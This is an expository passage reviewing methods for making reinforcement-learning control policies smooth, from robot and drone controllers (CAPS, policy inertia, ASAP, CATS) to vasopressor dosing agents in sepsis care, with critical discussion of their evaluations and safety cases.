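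Seyde and colleagues then tested how much performance a robot loses when it uses only the most extreme commands. Most algorithms draw each command from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution that covers the whole range. The researchers replaced it with a weighted coin toss between the maximum and the minimum for each joint. They tested this with four learning algorithms on simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk and a four-legged one run. The coin-toss policies generally performed as well as the Gaussian ones. They also coped about as well when the researchers changed a robot's mass or friction, or delayed and corrupted its sensor readings. This is likely because a heavy limb responds slowly, so its motion smooths out the jumps in the command.

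The Gaussian policies had also mostly drifted to extreme actions. When Seyde and colleagues trained two-valued policies to copy them, the copies performed well on every task except the humanoid. The agent varied its force more when it had to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it, a task whose reward already penalises effort. It used full force for the swing and almost none to hold the pole upright.

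The researchers next added a squared magnitude penalty, a change penalty, or both to the reward for the two-legged and four-legged robots. The change penalty required them to include the previous action in the state, much as ACAS X includes the current advisory. Commands became smaller and smoother, but the robots were only slightly more robust to disturbances, and the four-legged one scored lower on its original task. Penalties hurt performance more when rewards were rare. Gaussian agents penalised for effort ended up doing almost nothing, with a return of zero, because they had cut their effort before they found any reward. The coin-toss agents solved the same tasks because they could not reduce their effort and so kept exploring.

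Errors in the learned value estimate $Q$ can also make a policy jumpy. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) traces oscillation to the slope of $Q$, which sets the direction in which the policy adjusts each action. If the slopes at two neighbouring states point in different directions, the policy learns very different actions for nearly identical situations. The paper therefore smooths $Q$ itself, which made actions about as smooth as methods that act on the policy did.

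### Smoothing the policy directly

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, took the penalty out of the reward. They argue that a reward influences the policy only through a learned value estimate, which may be wrong, whereas a program can compute smoothness directly from the policy's outputs. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), adds two terms to the training objective:

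$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) - \lambda_T \left\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert - \lambda_S \left\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t) \right\rVert, \qquad \bar s_t \sim \mathcal{N}(s_t, \sigma)$$

$J$ is the usual objective and $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy outputs in state $s$. The temporal term, with weight $\lambda_T$, penalises the difference between the actions at successive states. The spatial term, with weight $\lambda_S$, penalises the difference between the action at the current state and the action at $\bar s_t$, a state made by adding a little random noise to the current one. Designers set the amount of noise $\sigma$ to match the measurement error they expect, so that a small sensor error does not produce a very different command.

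A one-dimensional tracking problem shows what goes wrong without these terms. The agent observes the gap between its position and a goal, then moves by exactly the value of its action, so the ideal action equals the gap. Mysore and colleagues found that standard algorithms instead learned something close to a two-valued policy. If the policy can only output 1 or −1 and the gap is 0.3, an action of 1 overshoots to a gap of −0.7, an action of −1 restores the gap of 0.3, and the cycle repeats forever. The temporal term penalises the change of 2 between actions at every step. The spatial term also applies, because gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 produce actions that differ by 2, whereas the ideal actions differ by 0.02. With CAPS, the agent learned a policy much closer to the ideal straight line.

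To compare controllers, the researchers needed a number for smoothness. They split the recorded commands into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform and computed

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

where $M_i$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of waves and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. Lower scores are smoother. A slow swing of strength 1 at one cycle per second adds 1 to the sum, while a tremor of strength 0.1 at 50 cycles per second adds 5. The score also depends on the size of the commands, since halving every command halves it, and a motor that receives a constant signal scores zero whether or not the robot is doing its job. Scores from different tasks are not comparable.

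Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS with four algorithms on four simulated tasks, and it lowered $Sm$ in all 16 combinations. On a pendulum task, CAPS reduced the TD3 algorithm's $Sm$ from 43.9 to 5.9 (in thousandths), but the return fell from −153 to −173 because the smoother agent took longer to reach the goal. On a four-legged walking task, average returns rose with all four algorithms.

### Test flights

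The researchers then trained controllers to make a racing-style quadrotor rotate at the rates the pilot requests on three axes. An earlier neural controller, Neuroflight, used an elaborate reward to encourage smooth commands. This worked in simulation, but in the air its commands oscillated enough to overheat the motors, and most of the agents trained this way were not fit to fly. The comparison also includes a PID controller, the standard engineering solution, which sets the command from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

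| Controller | Error in simulation (deg/s) | Error in flight (deg/s) | Current in flight (amps) | $Sm$ in simulation (thousandths) | $Sm$ in flight (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 11.36 | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 16.66 | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
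| CAPS (both terms) | 9.26 | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. Mysore and colleagues consider an average error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for real flight. The PID controller was the most accurate in the air, with little more than half the error of CAPS, but it drew two thirds more current. The results therefore support CAPS as a way to make a neural controller flyable and efficient, but not as a replacement for the PID controller when precision is the main concern.

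The temporal term alone gave smooth commands in simulation, but they were about 20 times rougher in flight, where sensor noise and unmodelled effects reached the policy. With the spatial term alone, the drone used the least current but followed the pilot's inputs least accurately. Using both terms gave the smoothest commands in flight, and the tracking error was almost the same as in simulation.

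The comparison with Neuroflight does not isolate the effect of the two terms, because the CAPS agents also had a much simpler reward, based on tracking error and a minimum thrust. On the other hand, the Neuroflight figures come from its developers' best agent, while the CAPS figures are averages over ten training runs. All ten CAPS agents were fit to fly, and each needed about a tenth of Neuroflight's training data.

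### Why not filter the output?

Engineers usually remove a tremor from a control signal with a filter, which averages recent commands before they reach the motor. Mysore and colleagues advise against this for neural controllers. A network learns how the machine responds to its commands, and a filter added after training changes that response. In the one-dimensional tracking problem, two common filters made a well-trained network overshoot and oscillate slightly, and a third made it lose control completely. The researchers had tuned all three to work well with a PID controller.

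Training the network with the filter in place causes a different problem, because the same command in the same observed state can then have different effects. If the filter sends the motor 80% of its previous output plus 20% of the new command, for example, the effect depends on that previous output. The agent cannot learn these effects unless its observations include past commands, which makes the learning problem larger. Mysore and colleagues got this to work on simple tasks but not on the drone.

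Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) are less negative about filters. In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, they call filtering effective and common in robotics, though they agree that past observations are needed and add that a filter can make the network's raw output oscillate more. The evidence against filters comes mostly from one toy problem and one drone, so it shows that adding a filter carelessly is risky but doesn't rule filters out.

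### Learning when to repeat the last action

CAPS measures the distance between two actions, which has no obvious meaning when the actions are "change lane" and "brake". For this kind of problem, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) count changes instead in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*. Their oscillation ratio is the share of steps at which the action differs from the one before. This is also the error rate of an observer who always predicts that the agent will repeat its last action, so the ratio is a crude measure of predictability too.

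Their policy inertia controller combines an ordinary policy $\pi_{\text{core}}$ with the option of repeating the last action:

$$\pi(a|s, a_{\text{prev}}) = \mu(s, a_{\text{prev}})\, \mathbb{1}[a = a_{\text{prev}}] + \big(1 - \mu(s, a_{\text{prev}})\big)\, \pi_{\text{core}}(a|s)$$

A second network outputs the weight $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is 0.8 and the core policy gives the last action a probability of 0.3, the agent repeats it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Training alternates between improving the core policy and holding it fixed while adjusting $\mu$ to improve the combined policy. The objective contains no bonus for repetition.

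Chen and colleagues prove that for any core policy, some choice of $\mu$ gives no more switching and no lower return. This guarantee is weak, because setting $\mu$ to zero everywhere satisfies it by leaving the core policy unchanged. The experiments are better evidence. On four simulated driving tasks and four Atari games, the controller switched actions much less often than standard agents and earned similar returns. The reduction was larger in heavier traffic. The researchers also tested agents that commit to an action for one, two, four or eight steps at a time. These switched less than standard agents but performed worse than the inertia controller after the same amount of training.

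Chen and colleagues object to putting a change penalty in the reward instead. Besides altering the task and adding a weight to tune, such a penalty guarantees no particular level of smoothness. When they tested a penalty of 0.05 for every change of action, it reduced switching on a two-way road but increased it at an intersection, where rewards were sparse. They suspect that the penalty pushed the agents into a poor solution early in training. This resembles what happened to Seyde and colleagues' agents when rewards were rare.

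*Athena-WBC* (2026) reports that smoothness penalties in the reward limit a humanoid robot's ability to follow a reference motion. Without any smoothing, however, the robot's commands had more high-frequency energy than an existing controller's in 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips. With CAPS, the robot followed the motions more accurately, but its commands were smoother than the existing controller's in only 584 clips.

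### Later methods and retests

The 2024 benchmark by Christmann and colleagues compared seven smoothing methods on eight tasks, with nine training runs for each combination. The most reliable was a hybrid of two earlier methods, LipsNet and L2C2. LipsNet uses a network whose architecture limits how fast its output can change with its input. L2C2 works like the spatial term of CAPS but chooses the comparison states based on how far the robot moves in one step. The hybrid improved smoothness by 26.8% on average, and its largest loss of performance was 2.8%.

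Those two figures exclude two of the eight tasks because results there varied too much between methods. One was landing a spacecraft. The hybrid had an excellent smoothness score, but its return fell from 170 to −281. With CAPS alone, it fell to −117. Christmann and colleagues suspect that the agents got stuck producing smooth actions before they had learned to land.

The researchers also ran every method on a real four-legged robot. Most of the differences shrank because they had varied the friction, mass and sensor noise during training, which made even the unpenalised policy smoother. In two of the three real-world tasks, several methods were less smooth than the unpenalised policy. L2C2 and the hybrid still did best overall.

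*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) presents ASAP, which changes both CAPS terms. CAPS generates similar states by adding noise, and some of these may never occur in practice. ASAP instead treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. It trains a predictor to forecast the next action from the previous state, then pulls the actual action towards the forecast. Its temporal term penalises changes in the difference between consecutive actions, $a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1}$, so commands of 1, 2 and 3 incur no penalty, while 1, 3 and 1 do. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) goes one order further and penalises jerk. In heating and ventilation control, its smooth policies switched equipment 60% less often.

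ASAP lowered $Sm$ by an average of 43.3% with the learning algorithm PPO and 27.9% with another, SAC. In a simulation of a Franka robot arm reaching for a target, the average error also fell, from 0.90 to 0.62 cm, so smoothing can improve precision when the task is to hold still. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, $Sm$ fell by 89.5% but the return dropped slightly, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to too much smoothing at moments that need rapid changes.

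Two later papers tested CAPS and ASAP again, and their own methods use only a temporal term. *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) removes the part of the term's influence on training that would work against the return. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents CATS, which raises the term's weight gradually from zero during training. The table gives the Hopper results, with the return first and $Sm$ second.

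| Test | Algorithm | No smoothing | CAPS | ASAP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak and Hwang | PPO | 2,902 / 1.71 | 2,362 / 0.28 | 2,691 / 0.18 | – |
| Ko and colleagues | TD3 | 3,604 / 3.06 | 2,928 / 1.73 | 2,581 / 1.87 | 3,078 / 0.24 (DAMPER) |
| Ahn and colleagues | PPO | 2,658 / 1.16 | 2,440 / 0.47 | 2,780 / 0.44 | 3,002 / 0.22 (CATS) |

Smoothing lowered $Sm$ every time, but its effect on the return was inconsistent. With ASAP, the return fell 7% in the first test and 28% in the second, and rose 5% in the third. Returns also varied widely between training runs, so small differences mean little. Ko and colleagues found that a single temporal term with a well-chosen weight could beat several of the more elaborate methods on both $Sm$ and return.

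CATS reduced $Sm$ the most on average, by 63.2%, and did not lower the average return on any of the three walking and hopping tasks. The comparison somewhat favours CATS, because Ahn and colleagues tuned it for these tests but took the settings for CAPS and ASAP from the earlier ASAP experiments. Gradually increasing the smoothing weight seems to matter. With SAC on a four-legged walking task, the return was 3,656 without smoothing, 2,572 with the full weight from the start, and 4,251 with the gradual increase.

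Ahn and colleagues also dispute the claim that a policy needs a separate spatial term. If two states can lead to the same next state, the temporal term pulls the actions at both towards the action at that next state. If both actions are within 0.1 of that action, they are within 0.2 of each other. In simulations with heavy sensor noise, the Hopper policy with CATS was still smoother than the unpenalised one (0.63 against 1.94) and had a higher return (1,743 against 1,343). This does not fully explain why the drone with only a temporal term flew roughly. The effect weakens when neighbouring states rarely lead to the same next state. The physical tests of CATS also used a robot that reached for targets and placed cubes, which is a gentler test than flying.

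### When a fast response is needed

A jumpy policy is hazardous in itself, as Neuroflight's hot motors show. But a change penalty also discourages sudden actions that prevent accidents, and how strongly depends on its exact form. Suppose a car must go from no braking (0) to full braking (1). With the plain distance in the CAPS formula, one jump incurs a penalty of 1, and so do ten steps of 0.1. DAMPER and CATS use the squared distance, so the jump still incurs 1 but the ten steps together incur only 0.1, which favours gradual braking. A spatial term is less of an obstacle to sudden braking because it only compares states that are close together, and a pedestrian stepping into the road changes the observed state a great deal.

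A penalty still allows the jump, so the agent can learn to brake hard if a crash lowers the reward enough and training includes enough near-crashes. In the inertia controller of Chen and colleagues, $\mu$ depends on the state, so the controller can resist a change of action in some states and allow it in others. Imposing a high minimum on $\mu$ made the car switch less but perform worse. In one simulated drive, the controller kept the car in its lane when the core policy briefly favoured a move to the right, then allowed a lane change to the left a few steps later. It also kept the car accelerating when the core policy favoured slowing down. Chen and colleagues regard this as correcting a needless oscillation, but the oscillation ratio would have improved just as much if the car had needed to brake.

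The standard measures can miss such failures. While testing DAMPER, Ko and colleagues tried a variant that kept the part of the smoothing term that works against the return. On Hopper it had by far the best smoothness score, 0.05 compared with 0.24, but its return was 317 instead of 3,078. A failure this large shows up in the return, but a slow reaction to a rare danger is less likely to, because both the return and $Sm$ summarise whole episodes, which consist mostly of ordinary operation. A designer who needs fast reactions has to test them separately, for instance by timing the policy's response to a sudden obstacle.

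Christmann and colleagues put their four-legged robot in an unfamiliar situation by lifting it off the ground or flipping it over. The unpenalised policies responded with bursts of rapid commands that could have damaged the motors. With the smooth policy trained using the LipsNet and L2C2 hybrid, the robot stopped moving until someone put it back on its feet. Stopping is safe for a robot that can rest on the ground, but a quadrotor that stopped its motors in mid-air would fall.

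## Limiting sudden changes of vasopressor dose in sepsis

The body clears norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, within minutes, so a patient's blood pressure closely follows the dose. Stopping the drug abruptly or cutting the dose sharply can make blood pressure collapse, while a sharp increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors and nurses therefore change the dose gradually, but a learned policy will not do so unless its training favours gradual changes.

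In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, a reanalysis of a clinical trial, gives estimates of 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the severe form, blood pressure falls too low to supply the organs. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids (mostly salt water) to refill the circulation, and vasopressors, usually aiming for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of at least 65 mmHg. The 2026 international guideline, summarised in NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines*, recommends giving fluids before vasopressors. The best doses of both remain uncertain, so researchers have tried to learn them from hospital records.

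### The AI Clinician

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning agent that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. Its reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Paul Festor and Matthieu Komorowski explain that the agent had no built-in rules against obviously dangerous decisions.

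The AI Clinician and many later systems learn from MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive care records. Researchers usually divide each stay into four-hour steps and describe the patient at each step with nearly 50 measurements. They record the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each step, then sort both into five levels, which gives the 25 combinations described earlier. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list the vasopressor levels in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, the unit for all vasopressor doses below unless stated otherwise:

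| Vasopressor level | Median dose | Doses included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none given |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 to 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.08 to 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.201 to 0.449 |
| 4 | 0.786 | 0.45 to 1.005 |

Doctors consider doses above 0.5 high and rarely exceed 1. The dose levels are unevenly spaced, so moving from level 3 to level 4 adds 0.516, nearly twice as much as moving from no dose to level 3.

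### Why the recommended dose jumps

A policy of this kind chooses the dose with the highest $Q$ in the current state, even if the next-best dose is almost as good. Suppose $Q$ is 8.1 for no vasopressor and 8.0 for level 4. Four hours later, the patient's blood pressure is slightly lower and the values are 7.9 and 8.0. The recommended dose then rises from zero to 0.786, the level 4 dose, for an estimated gain of 0.1 in $Q$. If such sudden changes harm patients, the harm could in principle lower $Q$, but clinicians rarely make these changes, so the records contain few examples to learn from.

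The policy also lacks the patient's history. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, show that physicians gave different vasopressor doses to patients in the same recorded state, depending on what had happened before. A policy based only on the current state has to treat these patients alike. They also found that an algorithm that picks doses on a continuous scale changed the dose by more than 0.75 in 21% of its recommendations, compared with 2.45% for physicians, so coarse dose levels cannot be the only cause of sudden changes.

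### From a hazard to a safety requirement

In 2020, Jia and colleagues modified a policy to reduce these jumps. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) sets out the safety engineering behind the change, starting with the agent's role in hospital work. A doctor decides on doses, then sees the agent's recommendation and makes a final decision, and a nurse gives the drugs. Because the doctor decides before seeing the recommendation, researchers can measure how much the agent influences the final decision.

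Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then examined each step of this process for omissions, unnecessary actions, delays and errors. They identified six hazards in vasopressor treatment: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change between consecutive doses, and a delay. They did not count early treatment as a hazard, because researchers are still studying whether it helps.

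The team found 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Some don't involve the agent, such as a kinked infusion line or a nurse's calculation error. In another, the agent recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it out of automation bias, which means trusting a machine's advice too readily. Five causes come from how engineers build the agent: its state, reward, training loss, settings and training data. The team wrote a requirement for each of these five. It also wrote an overall requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice", but did not define how close.

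### Changing the state and the loss

The original policy came from a double deep Q-network, an algorithm that estimates $Q$ with a neural network and uses a second copy of the network to steady the training. Jia and colleagues trained it with a final reward of +15 for survival at 90 days and −15 for death, plus smaller rewards when organ function and blood lactate improved. They then made two changes. They added the change in vasopressor dose from the previous step to the state, and they added a penalty to the training loss:

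$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q)^2\big] + \lambda_1 \max(|Q| - 20,\ 0) + \lambda_2 \max(|\Delta| - 0.75,\ 0)$$

The first term makes $Q$ match the observed rewards plus the estimated value of the next state, and the second discourages estimates beyond ±20. In the new third term, $\Delta$ is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one. The term penalises increases and decreases of more than 0.75. Of the five dose levels, only 0 and 4 have medians that far apart. A jump from level 1 to level 4 is a change of 0.746 and incurs no penalty. The new term is therefore closer to a penalty on jumps between levels 0 and 4 than to a general penalty on dose changes.

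As written, the formula's third term depends on the network only through which dose has the highest $Q$. A tiny adjustment to the network usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the term provides no useful gradient for training. Jia and colleagues also report results only for both changes together, so it is hard to tell whether the penalty or the extra information in the state reduced the jumps.

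### Fewer jumps and a lower estimated return

The researchers compared both policies with the clinicians' actual decisions for 2,160 test patients:

| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one jump between levels 0 and 4 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of time with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated return | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

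The modified policy produced the largest jump in dose in 77.5% fewer patients than the original policy did, but still in three times as many as the clinicians did. Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met, which is debatable. The modified policy also recommended vasopressors less often, 24% of the time, down from 38%, but this drop is too small to explain the whole reduction in jumps.

The original policy's estimated advantage over clinicians was 3.74 and the modified policy's was 0.91, so about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. It is unclear how much of that gain was real, because the researchers estimated returns with a patient model fitted to the records, and the model has little data on sudden dose changes, which clinicians rarely make. They give no margins of error, so even the remaining 0.91 may not be a true improvement.

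Jia and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations. This is weak evidence for either policy, because clinicians give the largest doses to the sickest patients. Even a policy of never treating anyone would differ most from the clinicians' doses in the patients most likely to die.

### The evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK requires safety cases in defence, nuclear power and railways, and the National Health Service in England requires them for health IT. The top claim in Jia and colleagues' safety case is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is under control. They divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly.

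The argument about sudden dose changes relies on six barriers: staff procedures and training, the infusion pump, the agent's design, its evaluation, the choice of patient data, and interpretability. The new state feature and penalty are evidence for the design barrier, and the counts of large jumps are evidence for the evaluation barrier. For interpretability, the researchers trained a simpler model to predict whether the policy would recommend any vasopressor, then ranked the measurements by their influence. An organ failure score ranked highest, while gender and readmission had little influence. This suggests that the policy responds to sensible signs, but the simpler model does not predict dose size, so it cannot explain why a recommended dose rises from low to high.

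The argument does not depend on the agent being perfect, because a doctor can reject a bad recommendation. However, the doctor is a weaker safeguard if automation bias is common, and the 2021 work did not measure it. Festor and Komorowski describe later plans to test the AI Clinician in a realistic simulation of an intensive care unit, partly to see how much doctors trust it. The safety case also develops the argument for only one of the six hazards and leaves delayed treatment for later, although a limit on sudden dose changes could itself delay treatment.

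### Penalising unsafe doses

The AI Clinician's developers worked with some of the same safety engineers on a different approach. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazards that cover both too little and too much treatment. Central venous pressure, which appears in the table, is the pressure in a large vein near the heart and a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

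| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 37.4% |

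The researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward for each unsafe decision in the training data, a penalty chosen by trial and error, and retrained the agent. Clinicians had made unsafe decisions in 21,489 of 984,269 cases (2.2%). The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 unsafe decisions (2.0%) and the retrained one 18,929 (1.9%). Penalising dangerous decisions can also lead an agent to intervene more. The retrained agent recommended low vasopressor doses more often, possibly to avoid leaving low blood pressure untreated.

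The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' was about 0. Part of this drop comes from the new penalties, which lower the score even if patients do equally well. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how many more patients, if any, would die under the safer policy.

Some of the "unsafe" labels may also be wrong. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have chosen to tolerate it. The data probably still include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, despite efforts to exclude them. Certain brain injuries call for unusually high blood pressure. A penalty based on such labels can discourage decisions that were right for reasons missing from the records.

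None of the four hazards concerns the change from one dose to the next, so the retrained agent could avoid all of them and still recommend large jumps in dose. Conversely, a policy that never gives vasopressors would get a perfect score on Jia and colleagues' test.

### Adding a filter after training

Even with penalties, the retrained AI Clinician made nearly 19,000 unsafe recommendations. Zhang and Mi (2026) therefore add a filter in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They first train a policy under four constraints from the 2021 sepsis guideline, using the Lagrangian method described earlier. The filter then checks each recommended action against the guideline and replaces any that violate it.

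The test used ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from MIMIC-III. Without the filter, the trained policy broke a constraint 22.88% of the time, which was still the lowest rate among the methods compared. Adding the filter reduced the rate to 0.41%, but it also changed about 21% of the policy's decisions, so the combination is in effect a different policy. The 78.4% survival estimate is for the trained policy alone and may not hold for the filtered version.

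Engineers could use the same kind of filter to cap changes in vasopressor dose. A short rule is easier to read and check than a neural network, but the filter will enforce the rule just as reliably if it is badly chosen.

### When blood pressure is collapsing

A patient whose blood pressure is falling fast may need a large dose increase at once, and a limit on sudden changes could delay it. Several clinical studies suggest that delay is harmful. In *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, patients who took longer to reach their target pressure were more likely to die within 90 days. *Timing of norepinephrine initiation in patients with septic shock*, a meta-analysis, links an early start with lower short-term mortality and a faster return to the target. In *Timing of vasopressor initiation and mortality in septic shock*, the link between delay and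 death was modest and came entirely from the 10% of patients who waited longest, more than 14 hours.

These findings support the objection only indirectly. Patients whose blood pressure is hardest to restore reach the target later and are also more likely to die for reasons other than the delay. The studies also measure how soon treatment starts or works, not how large each dose increase is. The case for speed is strongest when blood pressure is dangerously low. *Evidence for a personalized early start of norepinephrine in septic shock* warns that relying on fluids alone may then prolong the danger, because their effect on pressure is slow and variable.

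The limit used by Jia and colleagues would rarely restrict an increase. A patient on no vasopressor can go straight to level 3 without a penalty and to level 4 four hours later. A patient on any dose can go to level 4 immediately. A stricter rule of one level per step would be far more dangerous, because a patient starting from nothing would not reach level 4 until 12 hours after the first dose.

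A more serious problem is that the four-hour steps hide how fast the dose changes. A nurse who raises the dose by 0.05 every ten minutes adds 0.75 in two and a half hours. The records then show a jump from level 0 to level 4, although each increase was small. Some of the 57 "sudden" changes by clinicians may have been gradual increases like this. A brief interruption of the drug can also be dangerous without affecting the highest dose recorded for the period. Limiting the difference between four-hour doses is therefore a poor substitute for limiting how fast the infusion changes.

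Hospitals often set the treatment target separately from the limits on dose changes. UW Health's *Intensive Care Vasoactive Continuous Infusion Titration* (2017) has the physician order a starting dose and a target such as a blood pressure, while a table limits how far nurses can adjust the dose. If the patient needs an adjustment outside the table, the protocol no longer applies. An agent could work similarly, recommending a target while a separate rule controls how fast the dose changes and alerts a doctor when that is too slow. Limits for nurses can be too tight. Salem Health's *Let's rely on a nurse's judgment for vasopressor titration* announced that nurses could adjust doses in larger increments, after earlier rules had left them little leeway.

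A policy can also avoid sudden dose changes by undertreating patients. Fang and colleagues trained a policy with a fixed penalty for vasopressor doses above 1 or more than 2 litres of fluid in four hours. It made no sudden changes because it gave almost no vasopressor, with a highest dose of 0.0011. They then had a network infer the constraints from clinicians' decisions, and the resulting policy also made no sudden changes. Its highest dose was 0.11, whereas 2.27% of physicians' doses exceeded 0.75. Fang and colleagues call this dosing appropriate, but it makes no allowance for patients in severe shock.

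Evaluations therefore need to check for missing dose increases as well as excessive ones. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) penalises vasopressor use in its reward, a type of penalty covered in the next section. It also reports an "Appropriate Intensification Rate", which measures whether the policy steps up treatment when the patient deteriorates.

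### Different limits for increases and decreases

One way to allow fast rescue is to treat increases more leniently than decreases. Licking Memorial's *Septic Shock ICU order set* (2024) does this for vasopressin, a second vasopressor. Nurses can start it at 0.03 units per minute, but have to withdraw it by 0.01 every 30 minutes. A penalty can have the same shape:

$$c(\Delta) = \lambda_{\text{up}} \max(\Delta - u,\ 0) + \lambda_{\text{down}} \max(-\Delta - d,\ 0)$$

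Here $u$ and $d$ are the largest increase and decrease in dose that incur no penalty. If $u$ is 0.5, $d$ is 0.1 and both weights are 1, raising the dose by 0.4 incurs no penalty, while lowering it by 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.3.

Because of this asymmetry, an agent that raises the dose by 0.4 after a faulty reading needs four steps, or up to 16 hours, to return to the old dose without a penalty. Repeated brief dips in blood pressure could keep the dose too high for days, which is the overtreatment that Festor and colleagues penalise. If the reward includes a penalty for every decrease, however small, it could even discourage necessary increases, because $Q$ for a higher dose includes the later penalty for lowering it. It seems safer to let the limits depend on the patient's condition, allowing faster increases when blood pressure is very low and faster decreases when it is high.

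Fang and colleagues also tried the opposite asymmetry, in a cost function they asked GPT-4 to write. It penalised large dose increases but no decreases, however large. That rule would discourage raising the dose quickly to rescue a patient, and would allow the drug to be stopped suddenly.

Hospital records can show how often clinicians make large dose changes and whether a policy's recommendations are similar, but not which limits are best. Clinicians mostly make large increases when patients are deteriorating, so high mortality after an increase does not show that the increase was harmful. Large decreases can look safer than they are if clinicians mostly make them when patients are recovering. The recorded measurements also reflect the doses clinicians gave, so they do not show what state a patient would have reached under the policy's earlier recommendations.

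Average returns are also too coarse to reveal harm to a small group. If a limit raised mortality by ten percentage points among the 57 test patients whose clinicians made the largest changes, about six more of the 2,160 patients would die. With rewards of +15 and −15, this would lower the average return by only about 0.08, while the original and modified policies differ by 2.83.

Randomised trials can test dosing rules more directly, at least for decreases. Jia and colleagues describe a trial in patients recovering from septic shock who were receiving both norepinephrine and vasopressin. Low blood pressure was more common when doctors reduced norepinephrine first than when they reduced vasopressin first, and the difference was large enough that the researchers stopped the trial early.

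## Charging for the amount of treatment in intensive care

A limit on dose changes does not limit the total amount of drug, because a constant high dose satisfies it. A magnitude penalty addresses the amount directly. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) use one in *MEDR* to learn policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis.

### Health gained minus treatment given

In their method, medR, the reward for each hour is

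$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\, C(a_t)$$

$\Phi$ is a health score that rises as the patient's measurements approach healthy values, so the first two terms reward improvement. $C$ is a penalty that grows with the treatment dose, and $\lambda$ is its weight. A language model selects the measurements for each disease and writes $\Phi$ and $C$ in code. For sepsis, the model selected blood pressure, heart rate, lactate, urine output, a measure of blood acidity, and SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. Older measurements count for less, and the whole score shrinks with time to discourage long stays.

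A reward with only health terms could favour heavy treatment. A vasopressor raises blood pressure within minutes, whatever is happening to the infection. In a sample reward from Xu and colleagues, a mean pressure of 57 mmHg earns 61% of the credit for blood pressure and 75 mmHg earns all of it. If a patient's circulation is failing, an agent can hold the pressure at 75 mmHg by repeatedly raising the dose, and the blood pressure score will not fall. The problem may show up later in lactate or urine output, but until then the extra doses do not lower the reward.

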